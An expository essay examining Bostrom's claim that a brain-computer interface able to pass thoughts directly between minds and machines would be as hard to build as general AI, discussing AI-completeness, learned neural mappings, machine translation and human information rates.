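# Whether Human-AI Interfaces for Superintelligence Require Solving General AI

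## What it means to connect a human mind to a superintelligent system

A brain-computer interface links a brain to a computer by recording brain activity, stimulating the brain, or both. Researchers have built these devices mainly for medical reasons, such as letting people with paralysis control a cursor or a robotic arm. Some people hope to use them to connect human minds to machines far more capable than any person, but people disagree about how hard that would be. If the interface could work only by containing something that understands what passes through it, its builders would also have to build something close to general AI, i.e. an AI that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. They could not use the interface to avoid that problem, which is central to AI research.

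Suppose a superintelligent system, one that greatly outperforms the best human minds, has produced a new theory of why some superconductors carry electric current without resistance at relatively high temperatures. Laboratories have confirmed several of the theory's predictions. A scientist who studies superconductors wants to understand the theory, and a company offers her an interface. What she would gain from the interface depends on what it does.

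### Recording, decoding and stimulating

Recording begins with an electrode, a small piece of conducting material that sits on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside brain tissue. The electrode picks up the small voltage changes that active neurons produce. Electronics then turn the signal from each recording site into a stream of numbers, called a channel. A single channel may mix the activity of many neurons.

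To use these recordings, a computer needs a decoder, a program that turns recorded brain activity into an output such as text, speech or cursor movement. To make one, researchers typically ask a person to attempt or imagine known actions, such as moving a hand to the left, and fit a statistical model to the brain activity that accompanies each action. The model uses part, possibly a very small part, of the neural code, which is the way patterns of brain activity stand for movements, perceptions, words or ideas. For example, a decoder for cursor movement has to capture how some activity in the brain's motor areas varies with the intended direction, but not why the person wants to move the cursor there.

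Electrodes can also stimulate the brain by delivering small currents that change the activity of nearby neurons. *Brain–Computer Interfaces in Parkinson’s Disease Rehabilitation* notes that an implanted electrode can sometimes both record and stimulate, and gives deep brain stimulation for movement disorders as an example.

Many devices do only some of this. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* defines the basic case as one-way, with a system decoding the user's mental state or intention and mapping it to a device's action. *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a review of uses in treating disease, also counts systems that convert outside stimuli into brain signals and systems that work in both directions. The wider definition suits the scientist better, since most of what she wants has to travel into her brain.

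A related device, which stimulates the spinal cord instead of the brain, shows how the steps fit together. *Brain-spine interface* describes an experiment in which Capogrosso and colleagues recorded from the cortex of nonhuman primates, decoded gait events, and used them to control electrical stimulation of the lower spinal cord, which restored patterns of walking. The result is striking, but the device needed to transmit only a modest amount of information. It had to signal when a step was due, but not where the animal was going.

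Devices also differ in how close they get to the neurons. *Applications of Endovascular Brain–Computer Interface in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease* uses "invasive" only for electrodes that go into the cortex and "semi-invasive" for those that lie inside the skull without piercing the cortex. It uses "noninvasive" for sensors outside the head, such as electroencephalography (EEG) sensors, which measure voltages at the scalp. Other authors call both kinds of implant invasive because both require surgery. This distinction is simpler, and it is the one that matters to a healthy person deciding whether to get an implant.

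Implants record sharper signals than noninvasive devices and can stimulate more precise targets. However, they require surgery, which carries a risk of infection, and the surrounding tissue may become inflamed and scarred, which limits how long the electrodes last. Noninvasive devices avoid surgery but have lower resolution and are more prone to artifacts, which are signals from sources such as muscles and eye movements that contaminate the recording. These are serious engineering problems, but solving them would not solve the problem of interpretation. Even if an electrode array recorded every neuron in the scientist's brain, researchers would still have to work out what the activity meant.

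### General AI, superintelligence and "AI-complete"

A general AI has human-level ability, while a superintelligence greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general cognitive domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the source of the dispute about interfaces, used much the same definition. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes on the book, he defined a superintelligence as any mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is neither a general AI nor a superintelligence.

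A person with a good enough brain-computer interface could in principle qualify as superintelligent, because the definition doesn't require the intellect to be a machine. Bostrom listed such interfaces among the possible routes to superintelligence, alongside AI, software copies of whole brains, biological improvements to human cognition, and networks or organisations of people.

People describe the difficulty of such an interface with a term from AI research, "AI-complete". They informally call a problem AI-complete when they think it is as hard as building general AI. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, credits the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s, citing Wikipedia. It is modeled on "NP-complete", a term from the mathematical study of computation. NP is a class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. For instance, a completed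 sudoku grid is easy to check, even if a large empty one is hard to fill. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick procedure can convert every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which had no public answer in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on speculation about secret mathematical results.

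The term "AI-complete", borrowed from "NP-complete", kept the idea that solving one problem would solve the rest, but mostly without the proofs. Mathematicians who call a problem NP-complete can show how to convert other problems into it, whereas "AI-complete" usually expresses a judgement supported by an informal argument. Shapiro gives several such arguments in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*. People have expressed, or could express, virtually all human knowledge in language, and a program needs encyclopedic knowledge to understand language, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. A robot that copes with new circumstances must be able to solve problems and learn. An ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence by learning it. Shapiro's argument for vision applies only if "interpreting" an image is understood broadly enough.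 Among vision tasks, interpreting a photograph the way a historian might may well require general intelligence, but finding the faces in it does not.

Researchers have applied the label "AI-complete" freely. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes AI-complete problems as "just too hard" and gives human-level vision and language as examples. Yampolskiy quotes the 1991 edition, in which all attempts "so far (1991)" had failed because of the context and intelligence the problems seemed to require. A later edition has the same sentence with the year changed to 2003. Yampolskiy also lists machine translation, commonsense planning, foreign policy, dreaming, and working out which sense of an ambiguous word a writer intends as candidates. He proposes a formal definition, modelled closely on the one for NP-completeness, and excludes chess because a starting position on the board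 can encode only limited information.

Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, can now translate between many languages, and it is not obvious what this implies about calling translation AI-complete. It could mean that translation never needed general AI and that the researchers who said it did were wrong. But these programs also have wide knowledge and many other abilities, which is roughly what Shapiro's argument about language would lead one to expect. The history is still a reason for caution, because a problem may look AI-complete when nobody has yet thought of an easier way to solve it, or when people have described it more broadly than any practical purpose requires. Anyone who applies the label to a brain-computer interface has to say which interface they mean.

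### Three jobs an interface might do

An interface might carry a person's commands to a machine, carry a machine's results to a person, or pass thoughts without words.

Suppose first that the scientist's interface carries commands. She wants to ask the system what its theory predicts for a new copper compound. Instead of typing the question, she silently forms the words or imagines moving a cursor, and a decoder produces the text. This could save her time, and if she were paralysed, it might be her only way to ask. It would not help her understand the theory, however, because the answer still comes back on a screen. The decoder also has a fairly contained task, which is to recover letters, words or directions of movement. The system then interprets the question.

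An interface that carries results would bring the answer to her. The system might send equations, diagrams or a simulation, which the interface might present through electrodes that stimulate the visual parts of her brain, or through an artificial sensation that grows stronger as the predicted temperature rises. An ordinary screen also presents results, so the benefit of an implant should be judged against a screen. With either, she receives the contents of the theory and still has to make sense of them.

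That last step can be a long one. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof was found with models made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, it ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it. The computer's check establishes that the theorem is true, so a reader may accept it without being able to explain why it holds. In the same way, the scientist could have the whole theory of her superconductors, and excellent reasons to believe it, without understanding it.

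Passing thoughts without words would close that gap, if it were possible. The scientist would know the theory the way she knows the theories she learned as a student. She could apply its concepts to new cases, notice where it might fail and connect it with the rest of her physics, without reading or hearing an explanation. Writers sometimes call this "downloading". The reading-group summary *SRG 4* uses the term when it reports Bostrom's view that such transfer seems infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

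A device might convey a theory from the machine to the scientist in one of two ways. A translating interface would itself convert meaning from one mind's code into another's. It would have to identify the theory in the machine's internal states, then produce a pattern of activity that stands for the same theory in this particular scientist's brain. A simple interface would pass signals by a fixed rule and leave the brain to interpret them. This could work for thoughts as well, provided that her brain learned to read the new signals, much as an infant's brain learns to make sense of signals from the eyes. Experiments would have to determine whether an adult brain can learn to do this with anything as abstract as a theory.

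Some devices that seem to transmit thoughts do something easier. When a person silently forms a sentence, their brain has already put the thought into a shared language. A decoder that reads out the sentence recovers those words, so it carries a command or a message. Similarly, electrodes that stimulate the visual cortex to produce a picture deliver a result, which the viewer interprets.

### Before and after superintelligent machines

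Interest in such interfaces rests on two hopes that differ in timing. The more ambitious is that people will become superintelligent before machines do. McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describes a path from humans to human superintelligence alongside the path from AI to AI superintelligence, and the forum post *Biological superintelligence* includes brain implants among the technologies it proposes as a solution to AI safety. The scientist would then not need a machine's theory, because she could have devised it herself. This hope depends on people becoming superintelligent first, which talk of "merging" with AI can obscure. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines by 2045, but he also expects an AI that can do everything a human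 can do by 2029. On that timetable, machines reach human level up to sixteen years before the merger. Time may be short in any case, since Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had already outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

The other hope is to keep people informed and in charge once superintelligent machines exist. The scientist might be advising a government on whether to rebuild its power grid around the new theory. She needs to understand the theory well enough to spot a mistake or a danger, though not as well as the system that produced it, and the system must comply if she decides to stop the project. An interface might help her understand the theory, but it could not by itself guarantee that the system would comply. A commenter in the *SRG 4* discussion expressed a similar hope about organisations rather than implants in particular,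 suggesting that hybrids of people and steadily improving AI could keep AI development under control. Another participant replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. That seems right as far as it goes, and the people in the hybrid would still, like the scientist, have to judge work they could not have done.

Bostrom defended the disputed claim that an interface able to pass thoughts directly between a human mind and a machine would probably be as hard to build as general AI. If he is right, there is much less hope that people could use such an interface to reach superintelligence before machines do, because the engineers who finished it would also have solved general AI or something equally difficult. The claim is less of a problem for the hope that people could use an interface to stay in charge of superintelligent machines, since general AI would already exist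 and the machines could help design the interface. A scientist trying to check such a system would then be relying on it, or on another like it, to translate its theory faithfully into her brain.

Whether an interface requires general AI may also depend on which of the three jobs it does. It can carry commands by decoding only a small part of the neural code, and it can deliver results through the user's working eyes and ears. Neither job obviously requires general intelligence in the interface. The requirement is most plausible for passing thoughts without words, and even there it may apply only to interfaces that translate the thoughts, not to simpler ones.

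## Bostrom's argument that passing thoughts directly is as hard as general AI

Bostrom compares brain-computer interfaces with other routes to an intellect far beyond the human on pages 44 to 48 of *Superintelligence*. He starts with practical doubts. Brain surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, so healthy people would volunteer only for a very large benefit, and a screen and keyboard already provide most of what an implant could offer them. Safer surgery would weaken these doubts but not his two deeper arguments, which concern what a brain can do with the signals it receives.

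The bottleneck argument (pp. 45–46) is that thinking depends mainly on making sense of data, so supplying data faster would help only if engineers also upgraded almost the whole brain. The translation argument (pp. 46–47) is that sending thoughts instead of data would require a translator about as hard to build as general AI. A reader can accept either argument without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both lead to general AI. In the bottleneck argument, the implant itself would have to be a general AI, whereas in the translation argument, engineers could build general AI with the knowledge they had needed for the interface.

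### The bottleneck argument

In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An implant would make a healthy person much more intelligent only if it raised the rate at which that person thinks and learns.
2. Making sense of data limits that rate. Receiving data does not, since the eyes already deliver information very quickly.
3. Faster input therefore helps little unless engineers also upgrade the neural machinery that makes sense of it.
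4. That machinery includes almost all of the brain.
5. An implant that greatly raised intelligence would therefore have to do the work of almost a whole brain. Bostrom calls it a "whole brain prosthesis".
6. A device that does the work of a whole human brain is a general AI.
7. A general AI would work as well in a metal case as in a skull, so nobody would need the surgery.

Some arithmetic shows why the third step is plausible. Suppose the scientist who studies superconductors needs one hour to take in the words and equations of a difficult paper and nine more to work out what they mean. An implant that delivered the paper instantly would cut the total from ten hours to nine, so she would learn about 1.1 times as fast. In general, if one step takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and a device makes that step *s* times as fast, the whole task becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.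 Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). If she works out the meaning while she reads, as people partly do, faster delivery may save her no time.

The same arithmetic shows a gap between steps 4 and 5. Suppose she spends six of her nine hours recovering results that she has forgotten or cannot hold in mind together. A memory aid that saved those six hours would make her 2.5 times as fast while being nothing like a general AI. Understanding may well use almost the whole brain without every part limiting it equally. Bostrom needs the stronger claim that no partial upgrade would achieve much. He could be right, since remembering a result and understanding it are hard to separate, but he does not argue for it. There might also be a period when engineers could build artificial versions of only some brain functions, and a hybrid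 of brain and machine could then outperform either alone.

Step 7 depends on what people want the intelligence for. A company that only wants better superconductors can leave the theory in the machine, but the scientist wants to understand the theory herself, and a general AI in a metal case does not give her that. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written with Bostrom, made a similar point about using interfaces to create an "aligned" AI, meaning one that reliably pursues what people intend. A reader quotes him in the comments on *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), an essay by the pseudonymous niplav. Shulman considered linking a person to an aligned general AI superfluous because the AI would have to exist first, and it could then provide the link if people still wanted it. That is a good reason not to rely on interfaces to make the first general AI safe, but it leaves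 open whether people would have reasons to want the link afterwards.

### What the 2014 reading group made of it

In October 2014, an online reading group discussed these pages in a thread called *SRG 4*. One participant, who had done doctoral work on brain-computer interfaces between 2006 and 2011, agreed with everything Bostrom wrote about them. The participant had started the book sceptical that one author could handle so many fields, and now trusted Bostrom more on the subjects they could not judge. This is decent evidence that Bostrom described the devices of the time accurately. It is weaker evidence that passing thoughts directly is AI-complete, because the participant gave no reasons, and expertise in recording from brains is not enough to judge how hard general AI is.

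Others questioned whether making sense of data is the bottleneck. One participant found this "far from obvious" and added that even if it is, the same data might be easier to understand in a different form. The participant then partly withdrew the point, saying that although people find it easier to use what is already in their heads, a message from an implant might be more like hearing someone read aloud without warning. Another participant had found faster reading and typing very useful, which suggested that their understanding could keep up with more than their natural pace.

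Someone else agreed with Bostrom but described the opposite experience. This reader might need only ten or fifteen minutes of further thought after each reading of an undergraduate physics textbook, but a few paragraphs on an unsettled subject could prompt so many ideas that the reader had to stop and go for a walk. The speaker in an interview published by the University of Pennsylvania similarly says that people can see and read much faster than they can understand text.

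These reports all come from introspection, and each may be accurate for different material. A faster supply of words would probably help someone skimming familiar news, but it mostly wouldn't help someone learning a new theory of superconductors, and the dispute about superintelligence concerns that harder kind of work. The suggestion about a different form is more promising than the one about speed, because a better format can make information easier to understand without changing the brain. For example, a graph can show in a second what a reader would take ten minutes to find in a table. But a screen can display the graph too, so an implant would have an advantage only if it delivered something that the senses could not.

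Participants also disagreed about more modest devices. One thought that remembering everything they had read would multiply their intelligence at least tenfold. Another wanted a direct link to ordinary software such as a spreadsheet, and claimed that using it properly would probably be enough to ace any standardised test. A sceptic argued that someone who was bad at tests would still struggle with reading comprehension and logic puzzles if given a laptop full of spreadsheets, because looking things up quickly does not enlarge working memory, the small amount of information people can hold in mind at once.

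The defender of spreadsheets responded that the user would also have a definition of every word, a tool that scored the emotional words in a passage, a classifier that recognised types of logic problem, and eventually something like Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The sceptic objected that they had not been discussing a program that solves the test for its user.

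This exchange fits the bottleneck argument quite well. Each time a plain link to a computer fell short, the defender proposed that the device do more of the thinking. But the exchange also shows that the argument may not establish that general AI is needed, since a collection of narrow tools might raise a test score considerably without amounting to one. Another participant expected AI, better tools and interfaces to be hard to separate, and thought it would all look like "a bit of a mess" in hindsight. If so, the whole brain prosthesis is one extreme, and Bostrom has said less about the devices in between.

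The group also briefly considered output from the brain. One participant noted that people can take in far more through their eyes than they can type, write or draw, and concluded that output was easier to improve than input. Bostrom had partly anticipated this when he imagined an implant that picks up a person's inner speech. He remarked that it would give a healthy user little more than a microphone with speech-recognition software would.

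### The translation argument

Someone who accepts that understanding is the bottleneck, taking nine of the scientist's ten hours, could propose an interface that sends her the finished understanding instead of the paper. Bostrom considers this proposal next and responds with the translation argument.

1. Brains have no standard format for ideas. Which neurons represent a concept depends on a person's experiences, genes and a certain amount of chance.
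2. A concept's representation probably extends across large regions of the brain that also represent other things.
3. No simple rule can therefore match the neurons of one brain with those of another so that thoughts carry over.
4. A thought can cross only if the people put it into shared symbols, which is what language does, or if an interface does that work for them.
5. Such an interface would have to turn firing patterns in one brain into patterns with the same meaning in the other, in real time.
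6. Building it would take a detailed understanding of neural computation at several levels.
7. That understanding would seem to let engineers build neuromorphic AI directly, i.e. AI that copies principles of computation found in the brain.
8. Building the interface is therefore "probably an AI-complete problem".

Bostrom hedges most of this argument, using "likely" in the claim about how brains hold meaning, "probably" in the conclusion and "would seem" in the step to neuromorphic AI. He also assumes that engineers have solved the immense hardware problem of reading from and writing to perhaps billions of individual neurons.

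Suppose the scientist wants to receive a colleague's thought about a copper compound. The colleague learned about the compound in a different laboratory, from different teachers, and associates it with a failed experiment the scientist has never heard of. Even if engineers could copy the colleague's pattern of activity onto neurons in roughly the same places in the scientist's brain, they would have no reason to expect her to think of the compound. How much two brains differ has to be settled by experiment, but the basic point is strong, and it explains why thoughts are unlike computer files, which open on a second computer because both machines follow the same format.

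The argument is less secure in its step from the absence of a simple mapping to the need for understanding. A machine can apply a very complicated mapping without anyone knowing why it works.

In another respect, Bostrom asks too little of the interface. He requires it to produce a pattern with the same meaning in the receiving brain, which assumes that such a pattern is already available there. The scientist already has the concept of an electron, so some pattern in her brain corresponds to her colleague's thought about one. If the thought involves a concept she has never acquired, she may have no corresponding pattern to activate. The interface would then have to change the connections between her neurons so that she retained the new concept and it affected how she thought about related things. "Downloading" whole areas of expertise, as some people hope to do, would require such changes,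 and making them looks harder than the task Bostrom called AI-complete.

### From two brains to a brain and a machine

Bostrom's translation argument concerns a sending brain and a receiving brain. It applies to the scientist and a superintelligent system only if the machine's internal states differ so much from her neural code that no simple mapping connects them, and there is no easier way to remove the difference than to build a full translating interface.

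Bostrom partly supports the first half. He compares brains with artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units whose connections change during training, and says that meaning in these networks is also holistic, with no neat set of separate memory cells. Another reason, from Niplav, is that AI systems may come to use increasingly alien abstractions that somebody or something will have to translate into human concepts. Two physicists at least have similar bodies and senses and much of the same education, while the scientist and the machine might share only the text and data its developers trained it on.

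The second half is more doubtful. Engineers can read every number inside an artificial network exactly, save a copy, change one unit and run the network again, and they can repeat this millions of times. Nobody can do this with the colleague's brain, so replacing the colleague with a machine would leave only one inaccessible code instead of two. Engineers could also train the machine to express its results in whatever form her brain handled best, whereas a colleague cannot choose a different neural code.

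Since a general AI could do the translating itself, Bostrom's claim matters mainly for interfaces built before one exists. These would connect people to narrower machines, such as a program that predicts the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. The interface would only have to translate the program's internal states, which would concern little besides materials, and that seems unlikely to require general intelligence. It might make a scientist very good at guessing which materials to try, but it probably would not make her superintelligent.

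### What AI-completeness would require

Bostrom uses "AI-complete" in the usual informal sense. He writes that somebody who made an AI that understood language as well as an adult would in all likelihood either already have general AI or be very close to it (p. 14). This standard leaves a good deal to judgement, and researchers have also proposed formal ones.

Like NP-completeness, the formal versions depend on reductions, which convert one problem into another. If a method turns every case of problem A into a case of problem B, anyone who can solve B can also solve A. To show that the interface is at least as hard as general AI, one has to start with a working interface and obtain general AI from it. Showing that a general AI could design the interface would show only that the interface is no harder than general AI.

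In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) proposed a model of computation that includes a human. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can pass questions to a human "oracle", a source of answers whose inner workings are not modeled. In the simplest version, according to Yampolskiy, the human can answer certain kinds of yes-or-no question in a fixed time. More realistic versions include how long the human takes, how likely the answer is to be right, and how the human responds to payment. The work a computation requires is then a pair, written ⟨Φ<sub>H</sub>, Φ<sub>M</sub>⟩ in the notes *AI-complete*, for the human's share and the machine's.

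Shahaf and Amir use reductions to relate problems to one another. For example, a text-to-speech program turns a written question into a spoken one, so a system that understands speech could use the program to handle written language too.

The interface does not fit this model well. Suppose a machine has to turn a recording of the colleague's brain into a pattern for the scientist's brain. It can pass the recording to a human assistant, but the assistant cannot read a table of firing times, so the machine has to do almost all the work. In vision and language, by contrast, humans can easily do what is hard for machines. People could help indirectly by labelling the data with what they were thinking during the recording, but the machine would still have to do the mapping. The model does not specify how much work the machine would have to do, so it neither supports nor refutes Bostrom's claim.

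Yampolskiy gives a definition closer to the one for NP-complete problems, and returned to the subject in a book chapter, *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (2013). Yampolskiy imagines a Human Oracle with the combined abilities of all human minds. An AI problem is any problem that this oracle can solve. A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

- It is itself an AI problem.
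- Some polynomial-time algorithm can convert every AI problem into it. "Polynomial-time" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input.

An AI-hard problem is at least as hard as an AI-complete one, whether or not people can solve it. Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to give answers that pass for a person's. The test could include any question people can answer, so a machine that always passed could solve every AI problem. Yampolskiy classifies programming as AI-hard but not AI-complete, because no human can complete some programming assignments.

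By this definition the interface is not AI-complete, since no person can turn the firing patterns of one brain into equivalent patterns for another. Yampolskiy lets the oracle use ordinary software to make data readable, but software that performed this mapping would itself be the interface. The interface could at most be AI-hard. This distinction is partly a technicality, because an AI-hard problem is no easier than an AI-complete one. But showing that the interface is AI-hard would still require a reduction, and the obvious attempt at one fails.

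Suppose someone tries to make a perfect interface pass a Turing test by encoding the question "Which metal conducts electricity best at room temperature?" as a pattern of activity in the colleague's brain. The interface produces the pattern that stands for the same question in the scientist's brain. If she knows that the answer is silver, she has answered the question herself, because the interface only preserves the meaning of a thought and answering requires a new one.

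A cleverer reduction starts from translation between languages. Consider the sentence "The magnet did not fit in the box because it was too small." A translator into French has to use a masculine pronoun if "it" is the magnet and a feminine one if "it" is the box. Choosing correctly requires knowledge of magnets and boxes, because the grammar allows either reading. An examiner could test much of a translator's knowledge of the world with enough sentences like this, which is one reason to think that perfect translation requires general intelligence.

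The trick works less well on thoughts. A colleague who thinks that the box was too small already has the box in mind, and presumably some of the colleague's brain activity reflects that. The interface would need its own knowledge of magnets and boxes only to fill gaps in the recording. Better electrodes might therefore reduce the general knowledge the interface needs, which would be unusual for an AI-complete problem.

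In Bostrom's translation argument, general AI comes from what the engineers learned while building the interface, not from the finished device, so the argument is not a reduction of this kind. The two problems could still be about equally hard in his informal sense, but only if the engineers had to gain that knowledge to build the interface and it was the right kind for building general AI.

The understanding needed to pass thoughts directly between brains might not be the kind needed to build general AI. Engineers might learn which patterns of activity in two brains stand for the same ideas without learning how either brain gets from one thought to the next. Similarly, a program that knows the rules of chess can convert the record of a game from one notation to another, but it may still be unable to play well.

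The best defense of Bostrom's argument uses his claim that meaning is holistic. Perhaps a pattern stands for superconductivity only because of how it relates to everything else the scientist believes about electrons, temperature and metals. If so, to find her equivalent of her colleague's thought, the interface would have to track many of those relations, including which conclusions she would draw from the thought. It would then contain a fairly rich model of how she thinks. It is unclear whether ordinary thoughts require so much context, but a thought about a new theory seems more likely to require it than a thought about the position of a box.

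Interfaces could also lead to general AI without such understanding. Niplav suggests that progress on interfaces could provide better access to living brains and so speed up whole-brain emulation, the running of a software copy of a brain. A similar but weaker case applies to AI that imitates human behaviour. This route seems at least as credible as the one through neuromorphic AI. However, the electrodes that collected the data would contribute most to the result, and Bostrom had set aside the problem of building them.

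### Learning the mapping from data

Engineers might also avoid the need for understanding. They could show the scientist and her colleague the same few thousand diagrams and record both brains. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the colleague's brain activity for diagram *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* the scientist's. A computer then searches for a function *f* that minimizes the total squared error, Σ‖*f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) − *y<sub>i</sub>*‖². If *f* also predicts the scientist's activity for diagrams not used in the search, it has captured something the two neural codes have in common, and nobody has to know what that is. If the same method worked for thoughts in general, the sixth step of the translation argument would be false.

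According to *SRG 4*, a version of this objection came up in the reading group when the organiser asked whether the differences between brains put "downloading" out of reach until after human-level AI. One participant thought general AI would probably arrive first, but did not think downloading was infeasible. What the participant called "dumb" machine learning had already had limited success in decoding images from activity in the visual cortex. The participant expected every interface to need tuning to its user, with a period in which its algorithms learned how that brain was wired. On this view, Bostrom may be right that general AI will come first even if he is wrong that passing thoughts directly requires solving it.

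A commenter called MSRayne went further in reply to niplav and proposed that people connect their brains and become superintelligent together without building general AI. Narrow AI systems would translate between the brains, and MSRayne thought these systems would almost certainly have to learn how to translate. This proposal comes close to directly denying Bostrom's conclusion, but MSRayne gives no evidence that a narrow system could do this.

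Bostrom knew that machines could learn mappings of this kind. Right after calling the interface probably AI-complete, he describes an implant that learned to relate activity in two areas of a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and asks whether such learning would still be feasible with many more neurons. Twenty neurons, each either active or silent, can form about a million patterns, while three hundred can form more patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe. No set of examples could cover that many, so learning can succeed only if the patterns that matter have some simpler structure that is similar enough in both brains for a program to find.

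Examples for learning the mapping are also hard to get. Engineers can show two people the same diagram, but not the same private idea. They could ask both people to think about a sentence, but then the ideas would be matched through language, and the program might learn to map only what language can express. A theory that exists only inside a machine provides no examples at all, so the program would have to learn from familiar ideas and extend the mapping to an unfamiliar one. Learned systems tend to be least reliable in such cases, which are also where the scientist would most want help.

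A small numerical error can also cause a large error in meaning. The thought that a compound superconducts below a certain temperature might produce nearly the same activity as the thought that it superconducts above that temperature. A mapping could score well on average and still confuse the two. Engineers could catch some of these mistakes by comparing the scientist's description of what she received with her colleague's description, but they would again be using language as the standard for judging the interface.

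These difficulties make it less likely that a program with no broader competence could learn to transmit arbitrary thoughts, but none of them shows that learning the mapping requires general AI.

### The precedent of machine translation

Machine translation is one way to test the objection, because researchers once thought it was probably AI-complete and machines now do it well. It also resembles the interface fairly closely, because a translator has to carry the meaning of an expression from one code into another, and the two codes do not match item by item.

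Early translation systems used grammars that linguists wrote by hand for each language. Bostrom explains (p. 15) that later systems built statistical models from large collections of text in two languages, and the programmers did not have to speak either one. In 2014 he described the results as imperfect but good enough for many uses. From about 2016, the main translation services moved to neural networks trained specifically to translate, which were much more fluent. General-purpose large language models now translate between many languages too, although they do better in languages with plenty of text to learn from.

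This history clearly favours the objection on one point. The engineers collected data and trained systems whose inner workings they only partly understood, without first working out how languages express meaning. Someone who argued in 1990 that good translation would require a detailed theory of meaning, and that this theory would then make general AI possible, would have been wrong about needing the theory. The sixth step of Bostrom's translation argument is the same kind of claim about brains and deserves the same suspicion.

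It is less clear whether translation needed general intelligence. The reply on Bostrom's side is that translation became very good partly because the models became more general. To translate a legal contract or a joke, a system needs to know something about law or what people find funny, and a system that has learned enough to translate everything may have learned enough to do much else. The models that translate best today also write software and answer scientific questions. On this view, the people who called translation AI-complete were right about what a complete solution would involve, and the machines acquired general abilities without anyone having to understand those abilities.

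The history of the technology gives this reply some further support. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Work on translation, a supposedly AI-complete problem, did help produce much more general AI, but it contributed a method of learning rather than an account of how meaning works. Work on interfaces might also lead to more general AI in this way, which would support Bostrom's conclusion but undermine his reason for it.

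The reply does not cover every kind of translation. The specialised networks of the late 2010s could do almost nothing but translate, yet people relied on them for news, correspondence and travel. In 1990 that would have counted as solving a large part of the translation problem. If interfaces develop the same way, a narrow learned system might carry a useful range of thoughts between two brains, such as images, movements or simple concepts, well before any system could carry a new scientific theory. Bostrom's claim would then be false of the first interfaces that deserved to be called translators, though it could still hold for the one the scientist wants.

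Computers learned to translate from millions of sentences that people had already translated, but brains also lack a comparable collection of matched thoughts. Each brain in effect has its own language, so translating directly between every two people in a group of a thousand would require 999,000 mappings, one in each direction for each pair. A common code would reduce that to 2,000, one into the code and one out of it for each person. Bostrom points out that people already have such a code in language, which they spend years of childhood learning to use.

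## How much information can pass between a brain and a machine

According to Bostrom, the human retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, worries more about how slowly people get information out of their heads. He thinks they are too slow to keep up with AI, and that an implant could fix this. Whether it could depends partly on how fast people can produce information at all, which researchers have tried to measure.

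### Counting bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) use the game Twenty Questions to make a first estimate of the speed of thought. If the guesser usually wins, the other player can presumably settle on any of about a million things in the few seconds before the questions start. Twenty bits in a few seconds is 10 bits per second or less.

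Predictable events carry less information. If action *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the average information per action is the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits. To find a person's information rate, researchers estimate the entropy of what the person might do in the next second and subtract the noise, which is variation that makes no difference to the task. For a typist, the choice of key counts as information, but yawning or holding a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not.

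A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. If the typist were equally likely to press any of about thirty keys, each keystroke would carry nearly 5 bits, for a total of almost 50 bits per second. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister explained this rate another way, saying that the typist could produce roughly a thousand different strings of letters in the next second, and that picking one takes about 10 bits. Typists also rely on the predictability of English, and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

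### The eye, the voice and deliberate behaviour

Estimates of the eye's data rate depend on which stage of the visual pathway they describe. Zheng and Meister calculate that the 6 million cones in one eye, at about 270 bits per second each, can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and at 50 spikes per second per fibre and 2 bits per spike, it could carry at most about 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a lower estimate by Koch and colleagues, which matches Bostrom's figure. Koch's team recorded from seven types of output cell in the guinea pig's retina, estimated 875,000 bits per second for the whole retina, and scaled this up to the million output cells of a human retina. Their estimate is the most useful of the three for Bostrom's purpose because it starts from recorded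 responses instead of a maximum firing rate.

Very little of the information that leaves the retina reaches awareness. *Vision* (2025) reports that people can recognise only about 40 bits of the roughly one megabyte that leaves it each second.

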